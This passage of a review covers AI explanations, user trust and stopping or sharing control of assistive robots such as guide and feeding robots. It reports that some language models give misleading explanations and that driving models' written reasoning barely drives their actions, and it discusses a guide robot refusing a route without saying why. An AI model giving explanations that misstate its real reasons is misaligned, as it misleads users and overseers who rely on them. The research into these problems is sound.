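Of the explanations given by Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the guide robot, 8.8% were highly misleading. Those explanations were for yes-or-no questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas, so the rate may be quite different for explanations about chairs in a corridor. The robot also uses the model to explain another program's decisions. When Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones written by a different model that had given the same answer, scores fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

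Self-driving cars provide closer evidence, because some driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) looked at cases where the written reasoning committed the car to going left or right. The model AutoVLA went the way it had stated in 187 of 202 cases, while Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly less than half.

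The researchers also rewrote the driving models' reasoning to see whether the path would change. For AutoVLA and ORION, changing the content moved the path only about 3% as far as blanking out the cameras did. The largest effect for Alpamayo-1.5 was about 19%. So the model whose words best matched its movements hardly depended on those words. Perhaps it derives both its words and its movements from the same camera images.

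When an assistive robot tells a user what it will do next, the message only has to match what the robot does, and AutoVLA would do fairly well at that. If the message explains why the robot is acting, it has to name the real cause, which a match between words and movement can't establish. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, therefore treat consistency between words and action as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

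Other driving studies also suggest that a model's written reasoning has little effect on how it drives. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues found that planning got much worse when they removed information about the car's motion and route, but barely changed when they removed the written reasoning. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), removing the reasoning slightly improved the driving of three models and slightly worsened that of a fourth. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) calls the written rationale "functionally decorative with respect to action".

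Some stated reasons may still be true despite these results. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object from the camera images, the models stopped citing it, so their reasoning at least responded to the scene. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that tests of faithfulness rely on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. An assistive product would need a faithfulness test on its own task.

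### Explanations from the robot's own records

A more reliable approach is to compute the reason from the program that made the decision. Love and colleagues store snapshots of what a robot sensed and did, and build a map of causes from its behaviour tree. When someone asks why the robot did one thing and not another, the software changes one fact at a time and works out what the robot would have done. For example, if lowering the frustration score from 0.8 to 0.7 makes the robot repeat the sequence instead of ending the session, then frustration was a reason for ending the session. If no single change alters the robot's action, the software tries combinations.

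To test a robot's explanation software, researchers altered one starting fact in simulation, such as the user's attention, and asked why the robot's behaviour had changed. In all 883 cases where it had changed, the altered fact was among the reasons the software found. Each search took at most about 1.3 seconds.

That is a much stronger result than any of the figures for language models, but the software often found several reasons. In the memory exercise it returned about ten on average and as many as 37, so a designer still has to decide which one a tired caregiver should hear. The method depends on engineers describing the causes correctly, because it can't find a link they left out. It also needs a decision program with explicit steps, which a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements lacks.

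An explanation can faithfully report why the robot made a decision and still be wrong about the person, as when the robot mistakes concentration for frustration and reports that "frustration was 0.8". This is a good argument for faithful explanations, since a vaguer one, such as "You seemed ready for a break", would hide the mistake.

Love and colleagues cite a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) notes that experts can easily interpret template-based narratives, but that these don't allow follow-up questions. It proposes a compromise in which a language model words the explanation using facts from a structured record of the robot's knowledge.

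The language model could still add or drop something, so a designer should have a program compare each message with the record before the loudspeaker plays it. This would be easy for a message of eight words. The guide robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist. A check against the waypoints would have caught any that the language model had invented, but not those announced because the robot's estimate of its position was wrong, since the record would then have been wrong too.

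### Speech, touch and the load of constant narration

At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, an eight-word message takes just over three seconds to say. A robot that gave a message of that length every three seconds would hardly ever stop talking, and at one every two seconds it would have to cut messages off or fall behind. The eight-word limit is also only an instruction to the language model, and two of the three sample messages that Young and colleagues print have nine words.

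Blind travellers also need their hearing for traffic, footsteps and the echo of a wall. Young and colleagues cite earlier studies in which blind travellers wanted meaningful, personalised feedback but worried about too much audio. One remedy is for the system to speak when something changes instead of on a timer. "Path clear" is useful once, after an obstacle, but repeating it every few seconds leads people to stop listening, and they may then miss "Stairs ahead".

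Repeating a warning can help when the repeat adds information. The blind and visually impaired participants liked hearing about an obstacle twice, once from a distance and again close up. One of them also wanted to know what the obstacle was and how big, because a traffic cone and a parked van call for different detours. This participant found exact distances hard to picture while walking and preferred "near" or "coming up", whereas some sighted participants wanted metres. Others suggested giving distances in steps.

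Both also liked the robot's definite tone, and one said that it "wasn't guessing", but its false announcements of turns sounded just as definite. Plain language should still express any uncertainty, and "Possible turn ahead" does so with only one extra word.

Touch can replace some speech. A user holding a rigid handle can already feel the robot turn, often before speech could convey it, and a vibration could signal a stop without competing with traffic noise. But touch conveys reasons poorly, since a tug to the right feels the same whether the robot is avoiding a chair or a hole. A sensible design would use touch for immediate movements and speech for reasons and for what lies further ahead. A user who can't hear would need the reasons in another form, such as large text or a braille display.

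A person with dementia may forget the start of a long explanation before it ends, so it is safer to give one action and one reason at a time, such as "Please wait. The soup is too hot." The system should repeat this whenever the person asks, without treating the question as a fault. People who want more detail can ask for it, and *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* describes a system that adapts the level of detail to the individual. Shortening an explanation is safe only if it keeps what the person needs in order to act. For example, "Wait" alone gives a hungry person no reason to wait.

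## What explanations do to users' trust and judgement

An explanation can make people trust a system more and help them make better decisions with it, but trust often increases without decisions improving. Most of what researchers know about older and disabled users concerns the effect on trust.

### Warmth and evidence in a home assistant

Mathur and colleagues tested whether older people respond to the facts in an explanation or to how an assistant delivers them. They showed 140 people, aged 66 on average, illustrated storyboards with sound. In these, a fictional voice assistant called Robin gave Arthur, an older man living alone, a reminder or an alert and then explained it.

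The situation was either routine, such as a meal or an errand, or an emergency, such as a fire hazard. Robin's explanations used either something Arthur had told it earlier or current sensor data. Every participant saw all four combinations of situation and explanation, with four storyboards for each. Robin had one of four personalities (agreeable, disagreeable, extraverted or reserved), and each participant saw only one of them.

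All four versions of Robin cited the same facts for a given storyboard and type of evidence. When it was time to take out the trash, the agreeable Robin said it thought "a reminder now might be helpful", while the disagreeable one told Arthur to "take it out now". Participants then rated Robin and its explanations on seven measures.

| Measure | Agreeable over disagreeable Robin (rank correlation) | Sensor data over past conversation, all situations (points) | Sensor data over past conversation, emergencies only (points) |
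|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (101-point scale) | 0.38 | −1.64 (not significant) | Not tested separately |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 0.37 | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.29 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 0.33 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Intention to adopt (1 to 7) | 0.32 | +0.25 | +0.55 |
| Reliance, by questionnaire (1 to 5) | 0.31 | +0.17 | +0.36 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) | 0.30 | +0.18 | +0.39 |
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 0.05 (not significant) | +0.17 | +0.26 |

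The agreeable Robin had a moderate effect on trust. The rank correlation was 0.33, which means that a randomly chosen person who heard the agreeable Robin would report more trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group about two-thirds of the time. The kind of evidence had a smaller effect, almost entirely in emergencies. For routine reminders, participants rated the two kinds about equally.

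This makes sense if an explanation has to answer the question the situation raises. "You told me you take the trash out on Thursdays" is a good answer to "Why now?" But if Robin reports a fire hazard, a heat sensor reading can show that something is burning, and Arthur's habits can't.

The effect of the evidence also depended on Robin's personality. When the reserved Robin cited sensors instead of past conversations, trust rose by 0.31 points and intention to adopt by 0.63. When the extraverted Robin did so, neither changed much. Mathur and colleagues suggest that terse wording may present sensor data more directly as the reason for an alert. The best evidence depended on both the situation and the personality, and no combination was best in every situation.

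The study could not have shown which version of Robin was best overall, because the researchers compared agreeable with disagreeable and extraverted with reserved, but not agreeable with reserved. They also had no neutral Robin, and participants called the disagreeable one "rude" and "condescending", so the experiment may show that rudeness reduces trust rather than that extra warmth increases it. The practical advice is still sound. One participant liked that the agreeable Robin's phrasing did not make Arthur "feel less capable of managing things", which matters to someone who already worries about losing his independence.

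More troublingly, trust rose even though the facts stayed the same. A polite assistant with a broken stove sensor would presumably gain the same trust. Robin's sensors were always accurate, so we can't tell from the experiment whether participants would have noticed a false alarm. Robin also always gave an explanation, so we can't tell whether explaining is better than saying nothing.

### When users blame themselves

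Arthur could walk to the kitchen and look at the stove, but blind people often use AI because they can't check by looking. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six blind or low-vision people in the United States about apps that describe photographs and about general chatbots.

The participants were careful when an error would matter. One would double-check a medicine but did not care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. Another scanned a product's barcode, then checked whether the AI's description matched. A third gave up on an app and called a human volunteer when the app behaved oddly with money or a document.

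But when the app got something less important wrong, participants often blamed their own photography. One said, "It's garbage in, garbage out," and listed bad lighting and standing too close or too far away as possible reasons. That explanation would sometimes be right, but a blind user usually can't tell whether the photo was bad or the app misread a good one.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 photos are bad, and the app misidentifies 12 of those and 8 of the 80 good ones. Bad photos are far more likely to produce an error, but 8 of the 20 errors, or 40%, still come from good photos. Someone who always blames the camera will be wrong about those errors, and may keep taking new photos of a bottle that the app can't recognise. They are also unlikely to complain to the company.

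To prevent this, an explanation has to distinguish the quality of the photo from the app's confidence in its answer. If the label is partly out of view, the app should report that and explain how to fix it: "The left side of the label is missing. Move the phone left." If the photo is fine but the app is unsure, the message should attribute the problem to the app: "The photo is clear, but I can't tell which of two medicines this is. Please scan the barcode." A stock warning that "the photo may be blurry" would make users blame themselves more.

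To tell users whether the photo caused a failure, the app would need a separate test of focus, lighting and framing, because a language model asked why it failed might falsely blame a blurry photo. Even an accurate message such as "The photo is clear" could make a confident wrong answer more convincing, so an app should suggest a second check for medicine however confident it is. Sakib and colleagues recommend "blame-aware" explanations along these lines, but they have not tested any.

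Participants also liked to question the AI. One described asking whether a shirt was really red, and the app checked again and called it maroon. This gives the user some control, but a chatbot may change its answer only because someone doubted it, so the user still doesn't know the shirt's colour.

Repeated photos have a similar weakness. One participant took three or four photos from different angles and believed the app if it said "bottle" three times. If the app were wrong 10% of the time and its errors were independent, it would be wrong three times in a row only once in 1,000 tries. But a model that mistakes shampoo for conditioner from the front may well do so from the side too. A barcode is a better check because it doesn't depend on the same visual guess.

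People readily treat agreement between an AI's assessments as a sign that the AI is right. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, some participants could see separate price assessments based on a car's photos and its specifications. They followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% in both cases. Seeing the assessments disagree, which might have prompted participants to think again, did not change their decisions.

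### Whether explanations improve decisions

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They saw a student's grades and other details, made a prediction, received the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants got no explanation, while others saw which details had influenced the AI, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

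Text explanations were the most persuasive, especially for people with no experience of AI, and they persuaded this group almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People in this group switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and 73.3% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. On the two ratios for appropriate reliance, their AI reliance was high but their self-reliance was only about 27%.

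People with AI experience did better. With text explanations, they switched to right answers 51.1% of the time and to wrong ones 36.9% of the time. That may be because they understood the explanations better or were more sceptical of AI in general. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences separately, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern that text explanations persuade people.

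Many participants can't have read the explanations closely. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI agreed with what they already thought in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Still, explanations can't do much to help people catch errors if people only skim them.

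Wrong suggestions can also mislead people who have experience of the task. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), they misled both tutors and online participants, whether the AI gave a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted text. The tutors were misled less often overall, but the groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave written reasoning alone.

A more promising approach is to give people the evidence itself. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes whether an explanation is understandable, whether it is faithful and whether it helps someone reach a goal. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which is included in the thesis, reports an experiment on whether explanations help people reach a goal. The researchers gave 208 online participants eight claims to check, such as one that a windmill can never generate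 the energy it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty. Participants could open two documents it had based its verdict on, then either use the verdict or ask for more research.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. They told right verdicts from wrong ones much better than the people new to AI whom Spillner and colleagues studied. But adding a written explanation of the verdict, or of the AI's uncertainty, did not significantly change either figure. Participants seem to have judged the verdicts mainly by the documents, perhaps because the documents could settle a claim, whereas a student's grades only make an outcome more or less likely.

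People checked less when they were given an explanation. Without one, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with one. This may have saved effort without doing harm, since they did not accept wrong verdicts significantly more often. However, the experiment was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, and people who trusted the AI more also reported using the documents less. Users could gradually learn not to check a system that is usually right.

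People were also more likely to check evidence that was easy to reach. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources, while almost everyone opened documents that were already on the page. An assistive system should therefore make its evidence easy to reach, though listening to two documents takes a blind user much longer than skimming them takes a sighted user. And if the same AI identifies a medicine and reads its label aloud, its reading of the label isn't independent evidence. The user could get independent evidence from a barcode, a raised mark on the box or a pharmacist.

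In the wider literature, explanations are only weakly linked even to trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20, which means explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. This correlation is weak by the scale the paper uses, although its abstract calls it moderate. It is also far weaker than the link between trust and satisfaction with explanations in the guide robot study. Results varied widely between studies, which suggests that the setting and type of explanation matter more than the average does.

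Explanations may work well even if they correlate only weakly with trust. In another article, Atf and Lewis contrast "trust enforcement", which uses selected facts to make people trust a system, with "trust empowerment", which gives them what they need to judge for themselves. An explanation of the second kind should lower trust in a faulty system, so an average across good and bad systems could be close to zero even if every explanation worked perfectly.

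It is hard to say how far any of this applies to vulnerable users, because few of the studies included them.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues | 140 older adults, most with experience of voice assistants | Opinions of a fictional assistant |
| Sakib and colleagues | 6 blind or low-vision users of AI | Their accounts of using it |
| Spillner and colleagues | 283 online participants aged 18 to 60 | Decisions with right and wrong advice |
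| Warren and colleagues | 208 online participants, aged 41 on average | Decisions with right and wrong advice |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 240 online participants | Decisions with right and wrong advice |

Three studies tested people's decisions, but none of them set out to recruit vulnerable people. The two studies of older or blind people did not test decisions. Atf and Lewis give no separate result for vulnerable users. Even the older adults in the study by Mathur and colleagues were comfortable enough online to take part, and none of them depended on Robin. People with cognitive impairment might respond quite differently.

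*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compared how 74 older and 56 younger adults responded when an AI argued against their answers to moral dilemmas. The older group reversed their answers more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The two groups reported similar trust in AI, so if the difference is real, a trust questionnaire might not reveal it. Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so a reversal isn't necessarily a mistake.

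We cannot assume that 73.3% of vulnerable users would accept bad advice. Blind people might accept it less often because they have learned to be cautious, or more often because each check takes them longer. A proper test would give them both right and wrong advice on a task they use AI for, such as identifying packaged food, and let them check it in their usual way.

### Whether an accurate system needs explanations

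If explanations improve decisions so little, designers might do better to focus on accuracy. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026, *Minds and Machines*) reviews several philosophers who think so. Alex John London argues that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can harm patients. Durán and Jongsma argue that people are justified in relying on an AI system if it is reliable enough, although their idea of reliability includes expert judgement as well as test scores. Krishnan adds that researchers can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, without looking inside the system.

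This argument works well for an insulin pump at night. Waking the wearer to explain each dose change would not help her. If trials show that an opaque program keeps her glucose in a safe range more reliably than an explainable one, she has a strong reason to choose the opaque one. She can tell how well it works from her glucose readings, and she doesn't have to decide anything while it runs.

Other philosophers object that people care about more than good results. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests, by planning ahead under a system's rules and getting mistakes corrected. Vaassen makes a related argument about people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. Lazar thinks power needs to be justified to the people subject to it, even when it is used for their good.

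A guide robot might refuse to take a blind woman down the street to her usual bakery. It may be right that the street is more dangerous than the alternatives, but she may be willing to take the risk, and more accurate hazard detection won't settle whether she should. If the robot stops without explaining why, it makes the choice for her, but if it tells her that there are roadworks, she can go anyway with her cane, ask someone for help or buy her bread elsewhere.

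The autonomy argument does not require full explainability, because she doesn't need to know how the robot's neural network works. General information about the robot's purpose, rules and error rate would help her decide whether to use it at all. But she could not learn from it whether today's refusal was due to roadworks or to a parked van that the robot had misidentified, which she would need to know to challenge the refusal.

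Buijsman accepts the arguments from autonomy but also defends explanations by their effect on outcomes. His main point is that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides what to do with its output. In an experiment he cites, 181 recruiters did worse at assessing job candidates with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. He also argues that people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest mistakes and stop them from happening again.

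An invented example shows how this could work for an app that identifies medicines. An opaque app is right 95 times in 100, and its users catch 10% of its errors, so they end up with the right medicine 95.5 times. An app with explanations is right only 92 times, but its users catch 60% of its errors, so they end up with the right medicine 96.8 times. But if the explanations also led users to reject two correct answers, that total would fall to 94.8, below the opaque app's. The argument therefore depends on how well explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the experiments on this are discouraging.

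Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement, but argues that they also fail to help people understand the AI, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would do. That is fair, but it could become an excuse if every explanation that fails is then said not to have been a real one. His better evidence comes from a few studies in which explanations designed for a particular task made the AI's answer easier to check, so people relied less on wrong answers. This fits what Warren and colleagues found about documents.

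He proposes giving opaque AI a role in which people can explain the final decision without it. One of his examples is a hospital system that suggests tests for sepsis but leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can justify it from the test results. A medicine app could similarly use an opaque model only to guide the camera to the barcode, then look up the product in a database. "The barcode is for paracetamol" is a complete reason, and nobody needs to know how the model found the barcode. The blind participant who scanned barcodes first had already arrived at much of this approach.

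The proposal doesn't help with the insulin pump, which has to act without waiting for anyone. But the wearer and her doctor still need to know afterwards why it acted as it did. If her glucose fell dangerously low at 3 a.m., they have to decide in the morning whether to change a setting or replace a sensor, and they can't work that out from the pump's excellent average performance.

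## Stopping, taking over and sharing control of an assistive robot

A user can override an assistive robot by stopping it or taking over its controls, and some robots share control with the user throughout. The feeding robot built by Nanavati and colleagues is a detailed example of stopping and taking over.

### How the feeding robot stops

The robot's emergency stop is a standard accessibility button within the user's reach. It works separately from the phone or tablet app that takes the user's other commands. This matters because two of the six people in the first study controlled the app by voice or with a mouth joystick, which they could not do while chewing.

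A small program called a watchdog checks 60 times a second that the button and the fork's force sensor are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If both checks pass, it sends an all-clear message, and the arm stops if half a second passes without one. A loose cable or a crashed program will therefore stop the arm too. If the button only sent a "stop" signal, a loose cable would disable the button, possibly without anyone noticing.

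The half-second delay lets the arm keep moving for a short distance:

distance travelled before braking = speed × delay

At an assumed speed of 0.1 metres a second, the fork could travel 5 cm between the button press and the start of braking. If the user takes a second to react, it travels another 10 cm before the press. So users can't count on the button once the fork is within about 15 cm of their face.

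The arm stops only after about 30 messages in a row go missing, which takes about half a second at 60 messages a second, so a brief glitch doesn't leave it frozen in mid-air. A shorter delay would stop the arm sooner but cause more false alarms. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which analyses a robot used in breast X-ray examinations, similarly recommends that a fault last for a minimum time before it triggers a stop.

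The feeding robot also stops automatically if the fork meets too much resistance. The limit is 1 newton as the fork approaches the face, roughly the weight of a 100-gram object. It rises to about 50 newtons while the fork is skewering food, because piercing a carrot takes more force than is safe on a face, and is 4 newtons the rest of the time. But a force limit works only after contact, and a push that is harmless on a cheek may injure an eye. The sensor is also in the fork assembly, so it may not detect the arm's elbow hitting a laptop.

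### Taking over in steps

Stopping the arm also interrupts the meal, so the robot also lets its user take back control gradually. When the user pauses the arm, the app offers options such as trying again or returning to the plate. If none of the options helps, the user can steer the arm manually by moving the fork in straight lines or turning individual joints. Users can also skip the app's options and switch to manual control at any time.

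Nanavati and colleagues first tested the robot on a university campus. Five participants with motor impairments and one of the robot's two disabled co-designers, whom the researchers call a community researcher, each ate a meal of their choice. Something went wrong at every meal; sometimes the fork missed the food, and sometimes the user pressed the wrong thing in the app.

| Person | Problems the user solved | Researcher interventions | Share solved by the user | Usability grade |
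|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 8 | 1 | 89% | D |
| Participant 2 | 2 | 10 | 17% | C |
| Participant 3 | 7 | 7 | 50% | F |
| Participant 4 | 22 | 3 | 88% | A+ |
| Participant 5 | 5 | 1 | 83% | B+ |
| Community researcher | 3 | 2 | 60% | A |

(The paper's running text gives 16% for Participant 1 and 88% for Participant 2, which appears to swap the two.)

The users solved 47 of 71 problems, or about two-thirds. Participant 4 accounts for nearly half of those 47, and full-screen pop-ups repeatedly got in the way of his app. Without him, the share drops to 54%. The researchers had not shown anyone how to steer the arm manually, so users might have solved more problems with that option. But 15 of the researchers' 24 interventions were physical, such as moving the plate or straightening the fork in the robot's grip. An app can't do these things, so a person eating alone would have been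 stuck.

Participant 1 solved eight out of nine problems but gave the robot a D for usability, perhaps because he used a slower version that typically took almost two and a half minutes per bite. The others typically waited between 60 and 101 seconds, while people without disabilities take 18 to 30. Even so, four of the five participants and the community researcher were confident that they would remain safe. They may have relied partly on the researcher who sat nearby, ready to shut down the software.

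During his ten meals at home, the community researcher could also use manual control. The robot brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself at six of the meals, and picked up at least 80% by itself at five. At the others, he mixed manual and autonomous control. For example, he let the robot place the fork above the food, then paused it and skewered the food himself. He said he would have been frustrated if the robot had just kept trying and failing.

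In some lighting, the robot was so bad at finding his face that he did not want it "nearing my eyes" on its own. He could steer the fork to his mouth manually, but that took many separate movements and was mentally tiring. His best solution was to change where the arm rests between picking up food and delivering it. From the new position, turning only the arm's first joint brought the fork straight to his mouth, so he could control it manually with one button press.

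The research team hadn't planned this. It worked because he could adjust the robot's positions as well as steer it, and could try out each change immediately. The fixed path presumably depended on his sitting in the same place, but he was already checking the robot's positions at the start of every meal.

### When stopping does harm

Nanavati and colleagues' arm can usually freeze without hurting anyone because the user can lean away from it, but not every user can do this. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), an earlier feeding study, included two participants with little or no neck movement, so the robot had to place food inside their mouths. If it had frozen while doing so, they could not have pulled away from the fork.

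Stopping a robot is more dangerous when it is carrying someone. Suppose someone presses stop when a robot has half lifted a patient from her bed to move her to a wheelchair. If the motors lose power, the robot may drop her. If they keep power and the robot freezes, she is left hanging, which may hurt her or make it hard for her to breathe. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state, the condition the robot enters when stopped, so that stopping does no harm.

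An international standard for machinery, which *Physical AI* (2026) summarises, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

None of these would put the half-lifted patient back on the bed. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for controlling what robots may do, recommends a gradual stop instead. The robot slows down, continues the current movement only until it reaches a safe intermediate position, such as the patient lying supported again, and then gives up control. The robot may still need to cut the power at once, even mid-movement, if it breaches a hard safety limit. *ARC-2* also notes that the EU's AI Act calls for a stop procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state".

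A gradual stop could confuse the person who asked for it. If she presses the button and the robot keeps moving, she may think the button is broken. A short message such as "Stopping. Lowering you to the bed" would help, and so would practising the stop before she needs it.

Legged robots have a similar problem even when they carry nothing. *Physical AI* warns that a robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, which matters to anyone holding the handle of a four-legged guide robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe state of a two-legged factory robot as standing still and balanced. The robot must not start again until someone resets it by hand.

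A manual reset keeps the robot from restarting unexpectedly, but in a home it could strand a user who can reach only the stop button. The mammography analysis lists misheard speech and mistaken clicks among the causes of accidental stops, and recommends a guarded button or one that a person must press and hold. Someone with weak hands might be unable to operate either, so it may be better to accept some accidental stops and make restarting easy.

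Someone else can hold the stop button instead. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which disabled dancers moved with robot arms while a second person held the button. In one recorded scene, a dancer who had taken off their prostheses was leaning back on cushions near a moving robot. They drew in their arms and glanced at the person with the button. Seven seconds later the robot turned quickly towards their legs, and the power shut off.

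The stop worked, but the dancer seems to have been uneasy well before it came. One participant remarked that the people involved would "necessarily have different stopping points". A helper can press a stop button that the user can't reach, but only the user knows when they have had enough. The two therefore need to agree on a signal, and the helper has to act on it even if the robot looks fine to the helper.

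### Recoverability

If no stop is safe at some point in a task, a robot may not be fit to do that task alone. Liu and Liu (2026) develop this idea in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, published in November. They argue that a medical robot's competence is necessary but not sufficient for letting it act. How much it may do should also depend on whether people could recover from its likely failures, which the paper calls recoverability. This has four parts:

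- **Detectability:** someone or something can tell that the action is going wrong.
- **Interruptibility:** it is possible to stop the action.
- **Reversibility or compensability:** someone can undo the effects or make up for them with treatment.
- **Bounded consequences:** there is a limit to how bad the result can get.

The override formula covers noticing a fault and stopping it in time. Liu and Liu's other two parts cover what happens if that fails. Applied to the robots described here, the four parts might look like this:

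| Failure | Detectable? | Interruptible? | Reversible or compensable? | Consequences bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feeding arm drops a bite | Yes, immediately | No, but this hardly matters | Yes, the arm can fetch another | Yes, usually a stain, or a burn if the food is hot |
| A feeding arm heads for the user's eye | Yes, if the user is watching | Only if the fork is far enough away | Perhaps not | Partly, by the force limit |
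| A lifting robot loses its grip on a patient | Perhaps only once she slips | Stopping may make it worse | Only partly, if she breaks a hip | Only if something else would catch her |

On this view, a feeding robot that drops one bite in five could be acceptable, while a lifting robot that drops one patient in a thousand would not be. When a robot fails the test, Liu and Liu would restrict what it may do, redesign it or refuse to authorise it. A designer could, for example, fit the lifting robot with a sling that holds the patient even if the motors fail, which would limit the harm without making the robot more accurate.

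Recoverability can also change during a task. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* proposes restricting medical software's authority before the acceptable ways of correcting it run out. For a lift, that means asking the patient to confirm while she is still on the bed and can refuse without consequence, rather than waiting until she is in the air.

These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent injuries. Liu and Liu write that their framework "requires empirical validation", and the software proposal doesn't establish whether it improves on existing safeguards. A useful trial would check whether different assessors judge the same robot the same way. They could easily disagree about what counts as a likely failure, or whether treatment can make up for a painful bruise.

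### Blending two commands

The user and the robot can also control the arm at the same time instead of taking turns, which is called shared autonomy. It is used mainly because steering a robot arm manually can be extremely slow. One participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study owned an arm with no autonomous features, and said that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. The study's robot took a minute and a half on average.

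Robot arms are hard to control partly because the hand can move in three directions and turn in three more, while a joystick usually controls only two or three of these at a time. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, adds that the signals disabled people can give are often noisy and tiring to produce. The robot's help makes the most difference in fiddly tasks. In *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control*, partly autonomous control of an arm was significantly faster than manual control for tasks such as turning a knob or picking up a ball.

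A shared system needs a rule that combines the user's command with the robot's, which engineers call arbitration. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, use a common one:

output = α × robot + (1 − α) × user

Here α is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the user has full control, at 1 the robot chooses the direction, and at 0.5 their commands count equally.

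Collier and colleagues also calculate the disagreement angle, the angle between the direction the user asked for and the direction the arm moved. Suppose the user pushes the joystick forward while the robot commands an equal movement to the right. The arm then moves α to the right for every 1 − α forward, so the tangent of the angle is α ÷ (1 − α).

| α | Disagreement angle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0° |
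| 0.25 | 18° |
| 0.5 | 45° |
| 0.75 | 72° |
| 1 | 90° |

When the two commands are directly opposed, the formula can keep the arm moving against the user's command. Suppose the robot aims forward, towards a user's face, and she pulls the joystick straight back. If α is 0.75, the result is 0.75 forward minus 0.25 back, so the arm keeps moving forward. In Collier and colleagues' system the joystick also sets the speed, so pulling back harder would bring the arm towards her faster. She could stop it by letting go, but a frightened person might pull harder instead. A shared-control system therefore needs a stop control that bypasses the formula.

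Many systems make this worse by raising α as the robot becomes more confident about what the user wants. That works well if the robot is right, but if it is confidently wrong about which cup she is reaching for, she has the least influence when she most needs it. Collier and colleagues avoided this by letting people set α themselves with a dial.

### The sense of agency

Sense of agency is the experience of causing an action. A person can lose it even when a robot does what they wanted, just as they can when someone correctly finishes their sentence. *Control Without Control* (2026) treats preserving this sense as a central problem for robots that decide by themselves when to act.

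Researchers measure the sense of agency in two main ways. The simpler way is to ask people to rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement". The other relies on an effect called intentional binding. People estimate the delay between their action and its result, and tend to give shorter estimates when they caused the result themselves. This avoids asking people directly about control, but researchers have questioned how well such indirect measures predict anything that matters to users.

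Collier and colleagues had 24 people guide a robot arm to a small can with a joystick, at settings of α that the participants could not see. Each person rated four statements about control after five of the grasps. Average ratings on all four fell as α rose, most clearly in the middle of the range. People could usually tell apart two settings that differed by 0.2, but not two that differed by only 0.1.

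The robot's help also made the arm's path shorter. Across 120 grasps, people reported more agency when the path was longer, with a correlation of 0.52. α probably affected both, since a robot that steers more takes a straighter path and leaves less to the user. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a longer path makes people feel more in control. The 120 grasps came from only 24 people, so they are not independent.

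Some grasps with a high α had nearly ideal paths and agency ratings above neutral, so the trade-off was not absolute. The review of shared autonomy reports that sharing control consistently preserves users' sense of agency and makes them more satisfied than manual or fully automatic control. Collier and colleagues' results don't support that as a general rule, since people felt most in control when they had no help.

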